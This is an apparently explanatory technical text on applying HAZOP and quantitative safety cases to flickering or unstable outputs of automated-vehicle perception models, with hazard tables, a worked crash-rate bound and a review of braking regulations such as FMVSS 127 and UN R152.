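A HAZOP team lists the system's functions or data flows and combines each one with guidewords, which are short prompts for ways it could depart from its design. For each combination, the team records possible causes, the effect and any safeguard. If the output is "pedestrian ahead", "no" could mean a missed pedestrian, "other than" a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist, and "late" a pedestrian reported only when she is already close. A slow confirmation rule might cause the late report, which would lead to late braking. Confirming high-scoring detections sooner could be a safeguard.

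*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes two weaknesses of the method. The number of combinations can become unmanageable, and the results depend heavily on the analysts. Analysts are also likely to overlook a problem that no guideword brings to mind, so the choice of guidewords matters.

The international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, suggests eleven guidewords: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) point out in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* that analysts may adapt the list to the system.

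### Whether instability needs its own guideword

None of the eleven words directly describes an output that keeps changing. If a detector finds a pedestrian in every other frame, "no" applies to the frames in between, but an analyst who reads "no" will probably imagine a detector that never finds her.

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, therefore add the guideword "intermittent" for an object that appears in some images but not others, or whose label changes from image to image. They concede that this could count as a special case of "no", but argue that a separate word encourages analysts to consider it. Their example is the pedestrian in Tempe, whose label changed repeatedly. Becker and colleagues had already included "intermittent" among the seven guidewords they used for a lane-keeping system.

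Molloy and McDermid's tables list leaving the road and a collision among the consequences when a lane-centring system receives no information about a bend. When it receives the information intermittently, the tables list only erratic driving that confuses and frustrates other drivers. But a car at 20 m/s that loses this information for two seconds travels 40 metres without it, which could be most of the bend. An analyst who writes "intermittent" should also state how long the gaps last.

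Two other guideword sets for learned models do not fill this gap. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, adapted the method to computer vision in 2015. They combined 17 guidewords with 52 properties of light sources, objects, cameras and algorithms, and had 947 entries after a year's work. Their guidewords include "temporal periodic" and "temporal aperiodic", but the examples, a lamp that flickers at 50 Hz and a light source that fails at random moments, are causes of unstable outputs rather than unstable outputs.

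The list is still useful for choosing test images. The researchers judged 289 entries relevant to stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance from two cameras, and found only 76 of them in KITTI's driving images. They ignored information from earlier frames to keep this demonstration simple, so they left out many effects that develop over time.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adds the guidewords "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". None of these refers to change over time. The paper's analysis of an underwater robot distinguishes temporary from permanent loss of camera data, but only as causes of the deviation "no action". Another team using the same guidewords might not make that distinction.

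A separate word such as "fluctuating" would be worth adding for distances, speeds and box sizes that jump between values. In an earlier example, the reported distance to a parked car varied by only 0.3 metres, but this made its estimated speed vary by about 4.2 m/s. Each distance might be accurate enough on its own, so "more" and "less" would not capture the problem. "Intermittent" does not fit either, because the car never disappears.

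Other methods of hazard analysis can identify instability in different ways. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands a controller gives. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists stopping a command too soon as one way it can be unsafe. A car that releases its brakes when its detector loses a pedestrian fits this description. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each part can fail, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes nondeterminism among the failures of tools and interfaces. This could prompt an analyst to consider run-to-run variation, which might not appear in a list of perception errors.

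### A hazard table for one pedestrian detector

The table below applies HAZOP to an imaginary car travelling at 20 m/s whose camera records ten frames per second. The car's tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections in five frames and drops her after five misses in a row. Its path predictor, like Uber's in 2018, discards her earlier positions whenever her label changes.

| Unstable output | Guidewords | Effect of the filter | Behaviour of the car | Hazard |
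|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missed in one frame | No, intermittent | Continues her track | Keeps braking | None, if the track was already confirmed |
| Pedestrian missed in ten frames in a row | No, late, intermittent | Drops her at the fifth miss, then waits for three new detections | Travels 16 m without her in its plan | Hitting the pedestrian |
| Label alternates between pedestrian and cyclist | Other than, intermittent | Keeps her box but erases her movement | Does not expect her to cross, so brakes late | Hitting the pedestrian |
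| False pedestrian in one frame | As well as | Rejects it | Does not react | None |
| False pedestrian in every second frame | As well as, intermittent | Confirms it and fills the gaps | Brakes on an empty road | Being hit from behind |

Counting output changes would not distinguish the first two rows, since each miss changes the detector's output twice. The filter removes the single-frame miss but only shortens the ten-frame miss to eight frames. It keeps the pedestrian's track through the first four misses, then has to wait for new detections after she reappears.

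Safeguards can also conflict. A tracker that kept objects for longer would bridge more of the ten-frame gap, but it would also prolong braking for the false pedestrian. The alternating label is easier to deal with because the path predictor could keep her earlier positions when the label changes, as Uber's later software did. This would work even if the detector's labels were no steadier.

The ratings apply only at this speed. At 5 m/s, the car would travel 4 metres instead of 16 while the pedestrian was missing from its plan, and it could stop in less than 2 metres after detecting her again. Molloy and McDermid therefore carry out each analysis for a described scenario, including the road type and weather. They also stress that many departures from the design are harmless.

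### From hazardous sequences to a crash rate

A hazard table identifies dangerous sequences of errors but doesn't show how often they would cause a crash. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a way to calculate this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Their template connects the errors measured when a detector is tested on individual images to claims about crashes involving the whole vehicle.

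It is built from hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, when a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, the dangerous sequences are those in which it misses or misplaces an oncoming vehicle for long enough to start turning.

For each pattern, the template splits the probability of a crash into three factors:

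P(crash) = P(crash | scenario, errors) × P(errors | scenario) × P(scenario).

From right to left, these are how often the scenario occurs, how often it includes a dangerous sequence of errors, and how often such a sequence ends in a crash. A cautious engineer can set the last one to 1. Adding up the results for all identified patterns, plus an allowance for unidentified ones, gives an upper limit on crashes caused by perception errors.

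The detector mainly affects the middle factor, and conditions such as rain or darkness can change it greatly. The template therefore splits it again:

P(errors | scenario) = Σⱼ P(errors | scenario, condition j) × P(condition j | scenario).

The last step is to calculate the rate of dangerous sequences from the rate of errors in single frames. Salay and colleagues call the formula for this the linking expression, which can differ between conditions. They suggest that position errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame. But if an oncoming car's paint reflects light in a way that confuses the sensor, the error will recur in every frame, and a formula that assumes independence would be wrong.

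### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues analyzed one pattern of missed detections in detail. A car with a speed limit of 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and PointPillars, a detector that uses laser scans, runs ten times per second. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine misses in a row. The approaching car then stops braking and may accelerate.

Their worst case begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. With the comfortable braking they assume, the approaching car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s by then. If it accelerates at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and its emergency braking of 2.86 m/s² needs 15.4 metres. Any longer interruption would cause a crash. That takes five missed frames on top of the nine that the tracker tolerates, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.

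An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of at least 14 is

Σ (from l = 14 to 55) C(55, l) × pˡ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ,

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to arrange l misses among 55 frames. The researchers measured miss rates separately for ordinary and crowded scenes, and used the upper limits of the 99% confidence intervals in the calculation.

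| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Weighting this by how often each type of scene occurs gives a limit of about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assumed one approach every 500 metres, so the limit on crashes was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second. That is about one crash every 5,000 km. This rate would be far too high, but it is an upper limit and not a prediction.

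Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the upper limit on the crash rate, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. They contribute so much because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames, which left a wide margin of uncertainty in the miss rate. The same calculation with measured miss rates instead of upper limits gives one crash in about 850,000 km. Testing more crowded scenes might therefore lower the limit considerably without any change to the detector.

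The calculation is also conservative because it counts 14 misses scattered over the whole approach as a crash, although the tracker would bridge most of them. But this can't make up for dependence between errors. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. At least one approach in 1,000 would then end in a crash, ten times the calculated limit, while the average miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that unusual cars need a different linking expression.

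### What standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by faults. A detector that flickers may have no fault in this sense, because its hardware and software are working as designed. Becker and colleagues note that the standard leaves the choice of hazard analysis method to the engineer.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, for example when low sun interferes with a camera. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Molloy and McDermid doubted in 2022 whether this approach was rich enough for increasingly complex systems. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to derive safety requirements for a model and choose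 its data. Neither document sets a maximum rate of flicker or prediction flips, so developers have to derive their own limits from the hazards of their system.

The numerical limits in vehicle regulations apply to the behaviour of the whole car. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover holes in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the car's deceleration. The mildest slowdown that Tesla drivers reported under cruise control, about 1.5 m/s², would be within this limit.

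These tests can catch a detector that consistently mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle, but they can easily miss one that does so only occasionally. A car that brakes falsely at one plate in 100 would pass a single run 99% of the time.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking is not yet mandatory. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to slower progress in the technology than expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also requested data on false braking and its risks.

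*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found it confusing that the government was meanwhile speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

The standard requires emergency braking to activate at up to 90 mph (40 m/s), which makes unstable detections harder to tolerate. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 100 metres to stop from that speed. The system must therefore decide whether to brake while the obstacle is still small in the image and its score may be close to the threshold. Lowering the threshold would increase false braking, and if the system waited for more frames, the car would travel four metres per frame at ten frames per second. More time to comply could help carmakers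 improve this trade-off, but cars sold in the meantime would not have to meet the stricter requirements.

UN Regulation 152, which applies to emergency braking in cars in Europe and many other countries, also requires manufacturers to design systems that avoid braking when no collision is imminent. It comes closer than the US standard to limiting inconsistent behaviour. The car must succeed in two runs of each test scenario, and if one fails, the tester may repeat it once. No more than 10% of all runs with car targets may fail, and no more than 10% of those with pedestrian targets. However, these limits apply to failures of the whole car on a test track, and a car that randomly failed 5% of runs would still pass any one scenario 99% of the time.

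Medical rules can require evidence of repeatability without setting a limit on variation. For example, US regulations for software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs require clinical data on how the results vary with the user and the camera, but do not state how much variation is acceptable. If a study includes several images of the same patient, the manufacturer must justify any assumption that the images are statistically independent.

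None of these rules sets a general limit on instability in a model's output.

### Specifying the model or the whole system

Some engineers want a target for the model itself, because a team that trains a detector needs to know when the detector is good enough, often before the rest of the vehicle exists. Molloy and McDermid add that the part of the system that makes decisions usually has nothing else to check the perception output against. Separate targets also make updates less work. When developers retrain a detector, Salay and colleagues' template requires new estimates only for the detector's single-frame errors, and the rest of the argument keeps its structure.

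Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive such a target from the safety of a whole system. The example is an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss the sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if it finds it in at least six. If misses are independent, the system meets this target as long as its model misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

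At a 10% miss rate, independent misses would make the system fail in about 0.005% of cases, a quarter of what the assessment allows. But if 80% of misses were followed by another miss, as in the earlier Markov chain, the same model would fail in 5.7% of cases, almost 300 times the allowed rate. A target for single images is safe only if the developer also shows that errors are close enough to independent, or sets a limit on how much they cluster.

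The argument for specifying only the whole system is that the danger of a flip depends on the tracker, the planner and the speed. A strict limit on flicker could force developers to spend effort reducing flicker that the tracker already removes. It could also reward a detector that consistently misses the same person. Tests of the complete car avoid both problems because they measure whether it stops for people and keeps going on an empty road.

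But a tracker can hide a worsening detector, as in the earlier dirty-lens example, and a few dozen runs on a dry test track may never include the conditions that expose the problem. A tester who sees only that the car stopped would not know how close the tracker came to losing the pedestrian.

A better compromise is to derive the model's requirements from the system's hazards and state them for sequences instead of single frames. For the imaginary car in the hazard table, it would be more useful to limit how often the detector misses a pedestrian five times in a row when she is close enough to require braking than to limit prediction flips in general. SMIRK already has a requirement of this form, that 99% of five-frame sequences contain at most one miss, but it doesn't distinguish two misses from five.

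Testing sequences directly takes a lot of data when the limit is strict. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous sequence occurs in at most one of 10,000 approaches to a stopped car, a tester needs about 30,000 separate approaches without one. At one approach every 500 metres, that means 15,000 km of driving. If every dangerous sequence ended in a crash, this limit would still allow one crash every 5,000 km. Showing that the rate is at most one crash every five million kilometres would take 15 million kilometres of test data.
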